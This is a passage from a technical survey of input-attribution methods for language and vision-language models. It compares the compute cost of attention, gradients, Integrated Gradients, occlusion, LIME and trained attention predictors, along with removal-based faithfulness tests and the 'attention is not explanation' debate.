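Based on the pass counts, occlusion should take (T + 1)/3 times as much compute as a gradient if B is 2F, and (T + 1)/2 times as much if B is 1F. The predicted ratio is therefore 9 to 14 for e-SNLI and 7 to 11 for the tweets, both close to the measured ratio of 12. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the predicted ratio for the movie reviews is at most 171 if B is 2F and 257 if B is 1F. The measured ratio is lower, partly because some reviews are shorter than 512 tokens.

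Shapley sampling needs about one forward pass per word for each random order. The ratio of 331 on e-SNLI would correspond to between 24 and 36 orders per text. Exact Shapley values would require a forward pass for every subset of the 27 tokens, or about 134 million passes.

LIME's figures are harder to explain, because it needed over a hundred times more computation on tweets than on e-SNLI pairs, even though the two have similar lengths. The e-SNLI ratio corresponds to only 9 to 13 forward passes, so LIME probably ran with very few samples there. If so, a badly fitted linear model may partly explain why LIME poorly matched the words people picked on that dataset.

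The figures for the other networks look less reliable. For the LSTM, a gradient reportedly takes less computation on movie reviews than on e-SNLI, although the reviews are about 30 times as long. The e-SNLI network had four layers and the movie-review network had one, but the extra layers can't offset the difference in length.

### Choosing the number of steps and samples

Users of Integrated Gradients can choose m by checking completeness, the property that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. The relative error is

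error = |Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) − (f(x) − f(x′))| / |f(x) − f(x′)|

In the saturation example, the error is 20% with 5 steps and 4% with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps, which they found enough to bring the sum within about 5%. Captum, a widely used attribution library for PyTorch, uses 50 by default.

Liu and colleagues used 20 steps, and also tried other numbers of steps on movie review sentences. They judged the scores by erasing the highest-scored words and measuring how far the output moved. Adding steps improved the scores more for BERT than for an LSTM, and they conclude that BERT's output changes less smoothly along the path. The number of steps that was enough for an older, smaller network may therefore be too low for a transformer.

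A practical procedure is to start with 50 steps and double the number until the error is acceptable. If the steps are evenly spaced, each doubling can reuse the points already computed, so going from 50 to 100 steps requires only 50 new points.

A small error doesn't guarantee accurate scores. If one word's score is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, the errors cancel in the sum. A small absolute error can also be a large relative error when the text and the baseline give similar outputs. An error of 0.1 is about 2% of a difference of −4.6, but 14% of a difference of −0.7.

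LIME has no known total to check against. Users can instead run it again with a different random seed and see whether the scores or the top words change. How fast the noise falls with N is easy to estimate in a simplified case. Suppose each copy keeps each word with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and all copies count equally. The standard error of a word's score is then about

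2s / √N

where s is the typical gap between the model's output and the linear fit. If s is 0.1, the standard error is 0.028 for 50 copies, 0.006 for 1,000 and 0.003 for 5,000. A word with a true score of 0.02 would disappear in the noise with 50 copies but stand out clearly with 1,000. Halving the noise takes four times as many passes. LIME samples and weights its copies differently, so the formula is only a rough guide.

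Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME with 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds on a laptop for a random forest, which needs much less computation than a large image network, where explaining one prediction took about 10 minutes. By default, their own software still uses 5,000 samples for text, while Captum's version of LIME uses no more than 50. For a 100-token text, LIME therefore needs far more forward passes than occlusion in their software, but fewer in Captum. However, 50 samples are too few to determine 100 coefficients by least squares alone, so the result then depends heavily on the penalty in the regression.

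Researchers who work with large language models also tend to use small samples. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) fit linear models of this kind to 32, 64, 128 or 256 randomly masked copies of a prompt for each explanation.

### When the output is a text

A classifier produces one label, but a language model that writes a 50-token answer makes 50 predictions. A user may want one heatmap for the whole answer or a separate one for each token. This choice changes the number of passes far more for some methods than for others.

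After the model has written its answer, one forward pass over the prompt and answer together gives the probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Occlusion therefore needs only one pass per removed prompt token to measure the change in all 50 probabilities. LIME can likewise fit 50 regressions to the same masked copies of the prompt.

A backward pass starts from one number, so a separate heatmap for each token of a 50-token answer takes 50 backward passes. Summing the log-probabilities of the 50 tokens gives a single number, and one backward pass from it produces a heatmap for the whole answer. The table shows the totals for a 100-token prompt and a 50-token answer, with m = 50, N = 1,000 and B = 2F, where F is one forward pass over the prompt and answer together.

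| Method | One heatmap for the whole answer | One heatmap per answer token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1F | 1F |
| Gradient | 3F | 101F |
| DeepLIFT | 4F | 102F |
| Integrated Gradients | 150F | 5,050F |
| Occlusion | 101F | 101F |
| LIME | 1,000F | 1,000F |

The plain gradient no longer has any advantage over occlusion, and Integrated Gradients needs the most computation by a wide margin. Much the same applies to a classifier with several labels, because occlusion shows how each word affects every label from the same runs, whereas gradient methods need additional backward passes for each label.

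Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* for models that reason in writing about an image. They divide the image into K regions and estimate how much each contributed to the text. The table gives their counts of passes beyond normal generation and their example with 50 regions and 2,000 output tokens.

| Method | Passes | In the example |
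|---|---|---|
| Masking each region | K forward | 50F, plus 1F for the unmasked image |
| Gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward | 1F + 1B |
| Raw attention, weights kept | 0 | 0 |

For one combined explanation of all 2,000 tokens, masking takes about 17 to 25 times as much computation as gradients. But the 51 forward passes for masking also yield a separate explanation for every token. Separate gradients would take 2,000 backward passes, for a total of 4,001F if B is 2F, which is about 78 times as much computation as masking.

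This advantage applies only if the explanation can wait until the model has finished. Anyone who wants to follow the explanation as the model writes has to repeat the masking for each new passage. With 25 passages and 50 regions, this takes 1,250 masked runs, although the early runs cover less text.

Kang and colleagues also timed the methods on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Per ten output tokens, attention took about 0.02 seconds, input gradients took 2.5 to 3.1 seconds (about 140 times as long), and AttnLRP took 2.3 to 2.8 seconds. Like DeepLIFT, AttnLRP sends scores backward through the network by special rules, but it has rules for attention layers and needs no reference.

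At these rates, explaining a 2,000-token answer would take about 4 seconds with attention and over 8 minutes with gradients. The real gap would probably be wider, since gradients take longer per token as the text gets longer. About half of attention's 0.02 seconds is probably overhead, because assigning random scores to the regions took 0.01 seconds.

### What the pass counts leave out

Two methods with the same number of passes can take very different amounts of time. Occlusion's 101 texts don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor (GPU) can process them in four runs, in batches of up to 32. Batching doesn't change the amount of arithmetic, but a single short text leaves much of a large GPU idle, so all 101 texts may take far less than 101 times as long as one text would.

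LIME's copies and the steps of Integrated Gradients can also run in batches, but Integrated Gradients runs out of memory sooner. Its backward passes reuse the vectors from the forward pass, so the software has to keep them for every layer and every text in the batch. LIME uses only forward passes, so the software can discard a layer's vectors once the next layer has used them.

In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the memory use and speed of explanation methods while Llama 3.1-8B summarized 70 news articles of 173 to 3,936 tokens. They tested rollout, AttnLRP, AtMan and their own method, MACS. AtMan suppresses attention to one input token at a time and records how the output changes. MACS multiplies each token's highest attention weights across layers.

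| Method | Peak memory (MB) | Increase over normal use | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16,088 | – | 7.46 |
| AtMan | 16,253 | 1% | 1.66 |
| MACS | 17,998 | 12% | 5.69 |
| AttnLRP | 24,112 | 50% | 3.49 |
| Attention rollout | 42,649 | 165% | 3.04 |

The increases are recalculated from the megabytes because Lan and colleagues divide the extra memory by the larger total, which gives lower percentages (62% for rollout).

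Rollout needs no extra passes, yet it used the most memory and was slower than AttnLRP, which needs a backward pass. This is because the attention matrices are so large. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the longest article, at 3,936 tokens, produces 32 × 32 × 3,936² attention weights, or about 16 billion. At two bytes each, they fill 32 gigabytes, twice as much as the model itself. For a 100-token text, the matrices take up about 20 megabytes.

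Rollout ran out of memory on the longer articles, and AtMan took too long on some of them. Their averages cover only the articles they finished, which makes both look better than they are. The speeds also aren't quite comparable, because AtMan produces one explanation for the whole summary, while the other methods produce one for every token the model writes. AtMan's low speed is expected of a method that runs the model again for each input token.

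Obtaining attention weights takes extra computation when the model uses fused attention code. FlashAttention, the best-known example, saves time and memory by computing the weighted averages block by block, without storing the full matrix of weights. To recover the weights, one can either run the model again with ordinary attention code, which takes at least 1F, or save the vectors that enter each layer and recompute the weights from them.

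Recomputing attention weights takes less computation than a full forward pass because it skips most of each layer's work. For BERT and a 100-token text, it takes about a sixth of the multiplications. Cohen-Wang and colleagues timed this approach for Llama-3.1-8B on an A100 GPU. Recomputing the weights they needed and combining them into scores took less than half as long as one forward pass and about an eighth as long as one backward pass.

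Together, these two ratios suggest that a backward pass took up to four times as long as a forward pass, rather than one or two times as long. If B is 4F, 50 steps of Integrated Gradients would take 250F, and occlusion would be faster for inputs of up to 248 tokens. Measuring both passes on one's own hardware is therefore safer than relying on either column of the first table.

Attention and gradients require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell use of a model online usually don't provide. Occlusion and LIME need only output probabilities. But these companies typically charge by the token, and occluding a 100-token text one token at a time requires about 10,000 tokens of input.

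Repeated runs can also be done once, during training, instead of for every new text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a small predictor that uses only the attention weights to estimate the effect of removing tokens. Training took about 64,000 forward passes, 32 for each of 2,000 examples. After about 2,000 explanations, the predictor has required fewer total passes than running 32 masked copies of every new text.

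## Which scores best predict what happens when words are removed?

If a method gives "dull" the highest score in a negative review, removing "dull" should change the prediction more than removing another word. A removal test checks this by deleting a method's highest-scored tokens, or keeping only those, then running the model again and recording how the output changes. The test needs no human annotations, so a method can do well even if the model relies on words that no person would pick.

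DeYoung and colleagues used the two most common forms in ERASER. If p is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text, then

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top k tokens)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top k tokens alone)

High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the top tokens. Low sufficiency, despite its name, means that the top tokens alone were enough to support the prediction.

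For example, the model gives the four-token review "film was dull ." a 0.75 probability of being negative. Attention ranks the full stop first, while occlusion ranks "dull" first.

| Top token | Probability of "negative" without it | Probability with only this token | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop (attention) | 0.86 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.25 |
| "dull" (occlusion) | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.29 | −0.23 |

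Occlusion does much better on both measures. But if we ignore the signs of the occlusion scores, both methods pick "dull" and the full stop when k = 2, so their results are identical. Because the results depend so much on k, researchers often remove more and more tokens and average over all the steps.

Both forms use only how the scores rank the tokens. To test the scores themselves, researchers can make many shortened versions of the same text by removing a random set of tokens each time. For each version, they add up the scores of the remaining tokens. The Spearman correlation between these sums and the model's actual probabilities is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). An LDS of 1 means that the sums rank the shortened texts in the same order as the probabilities.

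### Early results

Serrano and Smith ranked attention weights and erased them from the top down until the model's decision changed. With a better ranking, the decision changes after fewer erasures. According to a summary by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, attention weights predicted the effect of setting them to zero, but gradients predicted it better. Erasing a weight isn't the same as removing a word, though, because other hidden states may still contain information about that word.

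On ERASER's movie reviews, as mentioned earlier, removing LIME's top words affected the model more than removing attention's.

Atanasova and colleagues masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-scored, and measured how far the model's performance fell. Gradient methods did best. On e-SNLI, gradient × input combined by the L2 norm did well on all three types of network. LIME, Shapley sampling and occlusion were considerably less faithful by this measure, despite needing more computation. The study did not test attention, so it doesn't show how attention compares with gradients.

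### Training a predictor on attention weights

All these tests use attention weights unchanged. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead ask whether a model's attention heads together contain enough information to predict the effect of a removal.

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, answers a question about a football player's field goals. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to the three distances in the passage, which the answer repeats. Two other heads gave high weights to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging the weights over all heads ranked a more or less arbitrary token highest.

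Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), therefore gives each head its own coefficient θ. The score of token t is

sₜ = θ₁aₜ⁽¹⁾ + θ₂aₜ⁽²⁾ + … + θ_H aₜ⁽ᴴ⁾

where aₜ⁽ʰ⁾ is the attention weight that head h gives token t, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and H is the number of heads in all layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients for it.

In the earlier example with two heads, the first gives "waste" 0.6 and "boring" 0.3, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.5, so "boring" has the higher average. If the first head better predicts the effect of removing words, training might give the two heads coefficients of 0.9 and 0.1. "Waste" then scores 0.55 and "boring" 0.32.

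Training works as follows:

1. Let the model answer a prompt, and choose one sentence of the answer to explain.
2. Remove each token of the provided text with a probability of one half, by blocking all attention to it. Record the probability of the chosen sentence, and repeat this 32 times.
3. For each shortened text, add up the scores of the remaining tokens.
4. Adjust the coefficients so that these sums correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities, converted to logits.

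Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this for 2,000 examples, which required a one-time total of about 64,000 forward passes. The coefficients start out equal, so an untrained AT2 ranks tokens exactly as averaged attention does. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, the scores show which removals matter more, but not how far the probability will fall.

The experiments compared AT2 with averaged attention, the L1 norm of the gradient, and a separate regression for each example, which works much like LIME and uses 32 to 256 masked copies of the text. They covered news summaries and three question-answering datasets for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also included a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that reasons in writing before it answers, and here the methods attributed the answers to the earlier reasoning. Each of the six datasets supplied 400 examples. The measures were LDS and the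 fall in log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring tokens or sentences.

AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients, and did about as well as the regression with a substantial number of copies. Averaged attention did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging evidently obscured information present in the attention weights. Phi-3.5-mini's largest coefficients are in its middle layers, while the other two models' are spread more evenly, so no fixed choice of layer would suit all three.

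AT2 performed about equally well whether its coefficients were trained on the dataset in question or on a general one. Coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

In a more practical test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to discard passages before the model answered questions from HotpotQA, where only two of the passages matter. Answers improved, and AT2 helped more than averaged attention or the regression with 32 copies. The aim here was to correct wrong answers, whereas sufficiency measures how well the original answer is preserved.

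The AT2 paper acknowledges two limits that come from using attention. First, AT2 ignores interactions between tokens, so its scores can't capture the case in which "boring" and "waste" are each enough for a negative verdict. Second, attention helps the model form its whole distribution over possible next tokens. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it will probably attend to words relevant to both, so AT2 may credit words that favor "dog" even when the model writes "cat".

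### The same approach for images

Kang and colleagues adapted this approach to models that reason in writing about an image. Their method, vStream, typically divides the image into 16 to 128 regions, which tend to follow objects or blocks of text. It learns one coefficient per attention head to predict how much the probability of a reasoning step falls when the model can't attend to certain regions. Training again used 2,000 examples with 32 random masks each and took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. With 1,000 examples, the LDS exceeded 90% of its peak.

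The tests used four models and covered mathematics, science, documents, code and general questions. The table shows the lowest and highest of the four models' averages. Token activation maps compute scores from the model's intermediate activations.

| Method | LDS | Fall in log-probability, top five regions removed | Seconds per ten output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| vStream | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 | 0.02–0.03 |
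| AttnLRP | 0.69–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 | 2.3–2.8 |
| Token activation maps | 0.67–0.69 | 0.95–0.99 | 1.7–2.1 |
| Gradient | 0.62–0.64 | 0.76–0.84 | 2.5–3.1 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.02 |
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.01 |

If the logarithms are natural, a fall of 1.00 cuts the probability to 37% of its original value, and a fall of 0.30 cuts it to 74%. vStream therefore found regions that mattered far more than those found by averaged attention, and it took almost the same time.

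Random scores reach an LDS of 0.3, probably because they are never negative. When more regions remain, their summed score is higher, and the model's probability usually is too. If every region had the same effect, random scores between 0 and 1 would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.87 with the actual results. Averaged attention, with an LDS of 0.40, is therefore only slightly better than random scores.

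vStream's coefficients depended more on the training data than AT2's did. Kang and colleagues trained separate versions for one of the models, Qwen3-VL, on one type of task at a time. The LDS was 0.70 to 0.74 on the same type of task but 0.53 to 0.65 on the others. The gradient averages 0.64 on this model without any training, so a predictor trained on the wrong task may well be worse than a gradient. Training on a mixture of all five types solved the problem, with an average LDS of 0.72.

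The match between predicted and actual removal effects stayed stable when the model reasoned correctly, but declined after about 20% of the reasoning when it reached a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues treat this decline as a possible early warning of failure, but it also means the explanation becomes less reliable when a user would most want one. They trained vStream only on examples that the model answered correctly, which may partly explain the decline.

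### Combining attention without training

MACS, a method from Lan and colleagues, requires no training. For each token, it takes the highest attention weight from any head in a layer, multiplies it by 0.8 and adds 0.2, then multiplies the results across layers. A token with a maximum weight of 0.5 in one layer gets a factor of 0.6 for that layer, and a token with no attention gets 0.2. Adding 0.2 prevents one layer from reducing a token's score to zero when other layers attend to it strongly.

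They tested it on 350 questions from SQuAD 2.0, which Llama 3.1-8B answered from short passages. They blocked attention to between 1% and 20% of the passage's tokens, once starting with the highest-scored tokens and once with the lowest-scored. If the scores are good, the answer should change quickly in the first case and hardly at all in the second. The table shows the average similarity to the original answer across the different percentages, measured by ROUGE-L, a score for overlapping word sequences. A value of 1 means no change.

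| Method | Highest-scored removed first | Lowest-scored removed first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.609 | 0.932 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.619 | 0.933 | 0.315 |
| Attention rollout | 0.823 | 0.906 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.783 | 0.838 | 0.055 |
| Random scores | – | – | −0.006 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.02, so MACS and AttnLRP are practically tied. MACS and rollout both use only attention weights, but the gap for MACS is nearly four times as large as the gap for rollout. Rollout adds up every route through the network, and Lan and colleagues argue that in a deep model this includes many weak signals. MACS also takes the maximum over heads, which preserves the signal of a single specialized head that averaging would dilute.

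The experiment doesn't include occlusion, LIME, DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients. Lan and colleagues also say it is still unclear what consistent attention across layers means and how it relates to what other methods measure.

### Removing the same amount of text

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested attention and most of the gradient methods on Llama and Mistral models. They took attention scores from the last layer only.

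The starting point was an existing soft version of the removal test, which uses the scores as probabilities. In its sufficiency form, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying, and otherwise the test sets its embedding to zero. In the comprehensiveness form, the same token has an 80% chance of being zeroed. The test then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move, relative to how far they move when all embeddings are zero.

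The soft test is seriously flawed because methods with higher average scores keep more words. On movie reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, DeepLIFT kept 20 and attention kept 17, so random scores got a better sufficiency result than DeepLIFT (0.132 compared with 0.087; higher is better in this version).

Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 keep 47% of the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, which keep 33% without changing how the words rank. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and calculate the area under the resulting curve. The table shows their averages over five datasets for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B. Higher is better in both columns.

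| Method | Soft sufficiency | Soft comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient × input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Attention ranked first on sufficiency and a close second on comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines attention with gradients. It had an advantage because they chose its number of layers separately for each dataset and model, based on results from the same kind of test. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did slightly worse than random scores on comprehensiveness.

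The results were less clear for the two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one of them, the ranking depended on a single dataset, BoolQ, where comprehensiveness was above 1.5 for every method, while all values on the other datasets were below 1. With BoolQ included, DeepLIFT averaged 0.887, random scores 0.779 and attention 0.768. Without it, attention averaged 0.567, DeepLIFT 0.552 and random scores 0.502. On the other small model, all the methods, including random scores, were between 0.49 and 0.52. Soft comprehensiveness barely distinguishes good scores from random ones there, so it provides little evidence about which method is best.

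### Are shortened texts a fair test?

Every removal test is open to the objection that a classifier trained on complete reviews has probably never seen a whole review like "film was", so its output for that fragment may reveal little about how it processed the full sentence. Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier findings that models can remain confident after losing most of their input, even when the remaining words look like nonsense to people. A good sufficiency result could therefore reflect how the model reacts to fragments rather than how it processed the full sentence.

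Soft removal is one way to address the problem that texts with missing words are unusual for the model, since it avoids deleting a fixed set of top words outright. But Huang and Chan concede that zeroed embeddings can still differ from any natural text. Blocking attention, as Cohen-Wang et al., Kang et al. and Lan et al. do, at least leaves every other word in its original position. Lan et al. also remove no more than 20% of the passage. Developers could train a model on texts with missing words until such texts are no longer unusual, but the test would then describe the retrained model instead of the original.

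Random scores are affected by the same difficulty, so a method that clearly beats them has probably identified words that matter to the model. The comparison is not conclusive, because removing all the adjectives, for example, leaves a different kind of fragment from removing words at random, and one kind may be less like the text the model was trained on.

Huang and Chan found that most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Their results don't show whether the models need that much context for the task or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, tests that keep only a few words are less trustworthy than tests that remove only a few.

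### Does the test favor occlusion?

When only one token is removed (k = 1), comprehensiveness measures what occlusion computes, so no method can beat occlusion, provided that comprehensiveness and occlusion remove the token in the same way and measure the same output. Huang and Chan similarly say that Value Zeroing, which sets one token's vectors to zero at a time, should in theory be the upper bound on deletion tests that measure changes in probability.

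The advantage doesn't extend to larger k. If we use signed occlusion scores to rank the four tokens in the review by how much they support the negative verdict, the top two are "dull" and "was". Removing them lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.29. Removing attention's top two, the full stop and "dull", lowers it by 0.33. The drop is larger because the full stop's effect changes once "dull" is gone. The full stop weakens the negative verdict while "dull" is present, because it takes weight away from that word. After "dull" is removed, it takes weight away from "film", the only positive word left, and so supports the negative verdict.

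In two experiments, scores from altering one token at a time were not the best predictors of what happens when many are altered together. Occlusion did worse than gradients in Atanasova and colleagues' test, which removed many tokens together. Even at k = 1, occlusion had no guaranteed advantage, because its scores came from replacing tokens with zeros while the test replaced them with a mask token. AtMan suppresses attention to one token at a time, and Lan and colleagues' test suppresses attention to many tokens in a similar way, yet AtMan had the smallest gap apart from random scores.

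The objection is stronger against AT2 and vStream. Both learn from random removals, and their LDS measures how well they predict the effects of more random removals of the same kind. Some of their lead over gradients may come from this match between training and test. Cohen-Wang and colleagues openly define a token's influence as the effect of removing it. That is the right target for someone who wants to know what a removal would do, and predicting it with little compute is useful. A test that replaced words with plausible alternatives might show a smaller lead.

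The way tokens are removed can also favor other methods. Huang and Chan ran a version that reuses the attention weights from the full text, so a removed token's weight isn't redistributed to the rest. In the four-token review, removing the full stop would then change nothing, as gradient × input predicts when it holds attention fixed. In this version, DeepLIFT, gradient × input and the plain gradient all beat attention on sufficiency on both smaller models, but only by 0.006 to 0.015. Random scores were 0.07 to 0.09 behind attention.

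### What the extra passes bought

In Kang and colleagues' test, averaged attention had an LDS of about 0.40, and computing gradients, which requires extra backward passes, raised it to about 0.63. Once trained, vStream scored higher still without any backward pass. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that methods which mask the text anew for every example need at least 32 forward passes to match AT2.

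Huang and Chan's ordinary deletion test gives a different result. They removed the highest-scored tokens in steps of 5% and recorded how often the predicted label changed. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, averaged over two sets of movie reviews and BoolQ, along with the time to explain one IMDb review.

| Method | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Seconds per review, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
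| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 | 45.20 |
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.302 | 0.31 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.265 | 0.261 | 0.95 |
| Gradient × input | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.252 | 6.45 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.238 | – |

Value Zeroing took about 146 times as long as attention and did slightly better on Llama but slightly worse on Mistral. Integrated Gradients took ten times as long as gradient × input and did worse on both models. This may be partly because Huang and Chan used only 16 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. More steps might improve the scores but would also take longer.

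Attention's lead over the gradient methods comes from the movie reviews. On BoolQ, where the model has to answer a question from a passage, DeepLIFT scored 0.296 on Llama, while attention scored 0.239, barely above random scores at 0.229. DeepLIFT was clearly better than attention on this task and took about a second longer to compute.

The two studies also use different attention scores. Kang and colleagues average the weights over all layers and heads and apply them to regions of an image, while Huang and Chan take the last layer's weights for the words of a text. It is therefore worth running a small removal test on the model and task in question, with random scores for comparison, before spending compute on extra passes.

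## What does agreement or disagreement prove?

Removal tests check importance scores against the model's output. Jain and Wallace also checked attention against other importance scores, and that part of their case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Gradients and occlusion measure how much each word mattered to the prediction.
2. A faithful explanation must therefore correlate with them.
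3. Attention correlates with them only weakly.
4. So attention is not a faithful explanation.

The premise about weak correlation has the best support, though only for some models. Mean τ between attention and gradients was at most 0.47 on Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM, but reached 0.84 on the average encoder. They also admit that judging how strong a correlation should be is subjective.

Gradients measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, and occlusion measures how it responds to removing one word, so they show how much a word mattered only in those senses. In the review where "boring" and "waste" are each enough for the verdict, both methods give both words a score of 0. If attention gave each word 0.45, it would disagree with both methods and be a better guide to what produced the output. Jain and Wallace themselves write that gradients and occlusion shouldn't count as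 ground truth, only as measures with a clear meaning.

Two faithful explanations of one prediction can rank the words differently, contrary to the remaining premise. In the four-token review "film was dull .", gradient × input with attention held fixed gives the full stop a score of 0, while occlusion ranks it second. Both calculations are correct because they measure different things. If we ignore signs, τ is 0.55 between gradient × input and occlusion (with the usual correction for ties) and 0.67 between attention and occlusion. Anyone who graded these two heatmaps by their agreement with occlusion would therefore choose attention, which ranks the full stop first.

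### What disagreement rules out

A low τ does prove something if a single right ranking exists. Whenever two methods order a pair of words differently, one of them must have that pair wrong. The share of pairs on which two rankings differ is (1 − τ)/2, so without ties

τ(method 1, right ranking) + τ(method 2, right ranking) ≤ 1 + τ(method 1, method 2)

If attention and gradients have a τ of 0.40 on a movie review sentence, their τ values with the right ranking add up to at most 1.40, so at most one of the two can be above 0.70. The inequality is symmetric, so we can't use it to tell which method is less accurate, and we would need a separate reason to trust gradients before blaming attention.

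On DistilBERT, Neely and colleagues found an average τ of only 0.11 among the attribution methods, and 0.17 between them and attention. They point out that judging methods by agreement would imply that at most one of them is close to the ideal. They reject this test, since low agreement can't count against attention alone when every method has it. A stricter reader could keep the test and conclude that most of these heatmaps are bad, and the correlations are consistent with either view.

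In Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM experiments, gradients and occlusion agreed better with each other than with attention on every dataset except SNLI. Neely and colleagues' BiLSTM results are similar. The low agreement on DistilBERT therefore only slightly weakens Jain and Wallace's experiment, which was about recurrent networks.

The reply doesn't extend to DistilBERT, though, and even on the BiLSTM, gradients and occlusion aren't independent evidence, since gradient × input estimates occlusion. Their agreement supports the useful claim that a BiLSTM's attention is a poor guide to what happens when a word is removed, but this is narrower than the claim that "attention is not explanation".

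Neely and colleagues also object that two heatmaps can look alike and still have a Kendall's τ near 0, as in their example with "technically". This is a good reason not to rely on τ alone, but it doesn't explain their own low figures, because Pearson correlations gave similar results. Comparing only the top words requires choosing how many to compare (k), but they cite another study that found widespread disagreement whether k was fixed or varied with the text.

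Their most serious objection is that there may be no single right ranking. In one of their examples, the first sentence says that many more people still need help, and the second says that 10,000 people do. The methods highlight different words, with an average τ of 0.05, and it isn't obvious which word should come first, because a contradiction between two words depends on both. Without a right ranking, the inequality above doesn't apply. But this is mainly a problem with the vague word "importance". A more precise question, such as how far the probability falls when each word is removed, does have a right ranking, and a method can get it wrong.

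Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and letting people judge which explanations match their intuition. This tests plausibility, so their earlier paper's advice to use diagnostic tests instead seems better for anyone who wants faithfulness.

### An explanation or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the correlation results but dispute Jain and Wallace's other experiment, which replaced the attention weights. For the review with "waste", Jain and Wallace found very different weights that highlight "was" and still give an output of 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the output.

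Wiegreffe and Pinter answer that attention offers an explanation, but not the only one. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so the model combines 179 vectors into one number. The replacement weights must add up to 1 and produce roughly the same number. These two constraints leave about 177 of the 179 weights free to vary within limits. So alternative weights will nearly always exist, whatever the original ones mean, and finding some doesn't show that the original heatmap is false.

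Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. So they trained a second LSTM to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. On four datasets, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' weights reached 0.41 to 0.51 (the maximum is 0.69), while the predicted probabilities differed by only 0.01 to 0.04 on average. They concede that this result should make anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation hesitate.

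To test whether the alternative weights were as good as the original ones, they built a simple network that processes each word separately and made it average the words with weights from elsewhere. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
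| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The alternative weights did worse than equal weights on both movie review datasets. They did well on the anemia dataset, possibly because it is imbalanced and a few words are enough to predict the label.

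This is good evidence that trained attention weights aren't arbitrary. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because weights can help a second model without showing how the first one used the words. A hand-made list of sentiment words might help the simple network too. The LSTM processes the whole text before it assigns the weights, so the weights may contain part of its prediction, like the added letters in Bai and colleagues' experiment.

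Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the LSTM needed attention by training it with equal attention weights. F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They dropped both datasets, arguing that attention can't explain much in a model that does as well without it. Jain and Wallace measured their lowest correlations on 20 Newsgroups, so those figures may not apply to models that depend on attention. But τ on AG News was 0.35 to 0.42, so agreement isn't always low in a model that hardly needs attention.

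### The case for methods built for the purpose

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask who wants the explanation and what for. In most of the papers they discuss, the goal is to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user is a developer, who needs the explanation to be faithful. They see no argument for using attention as the explanation in this case.

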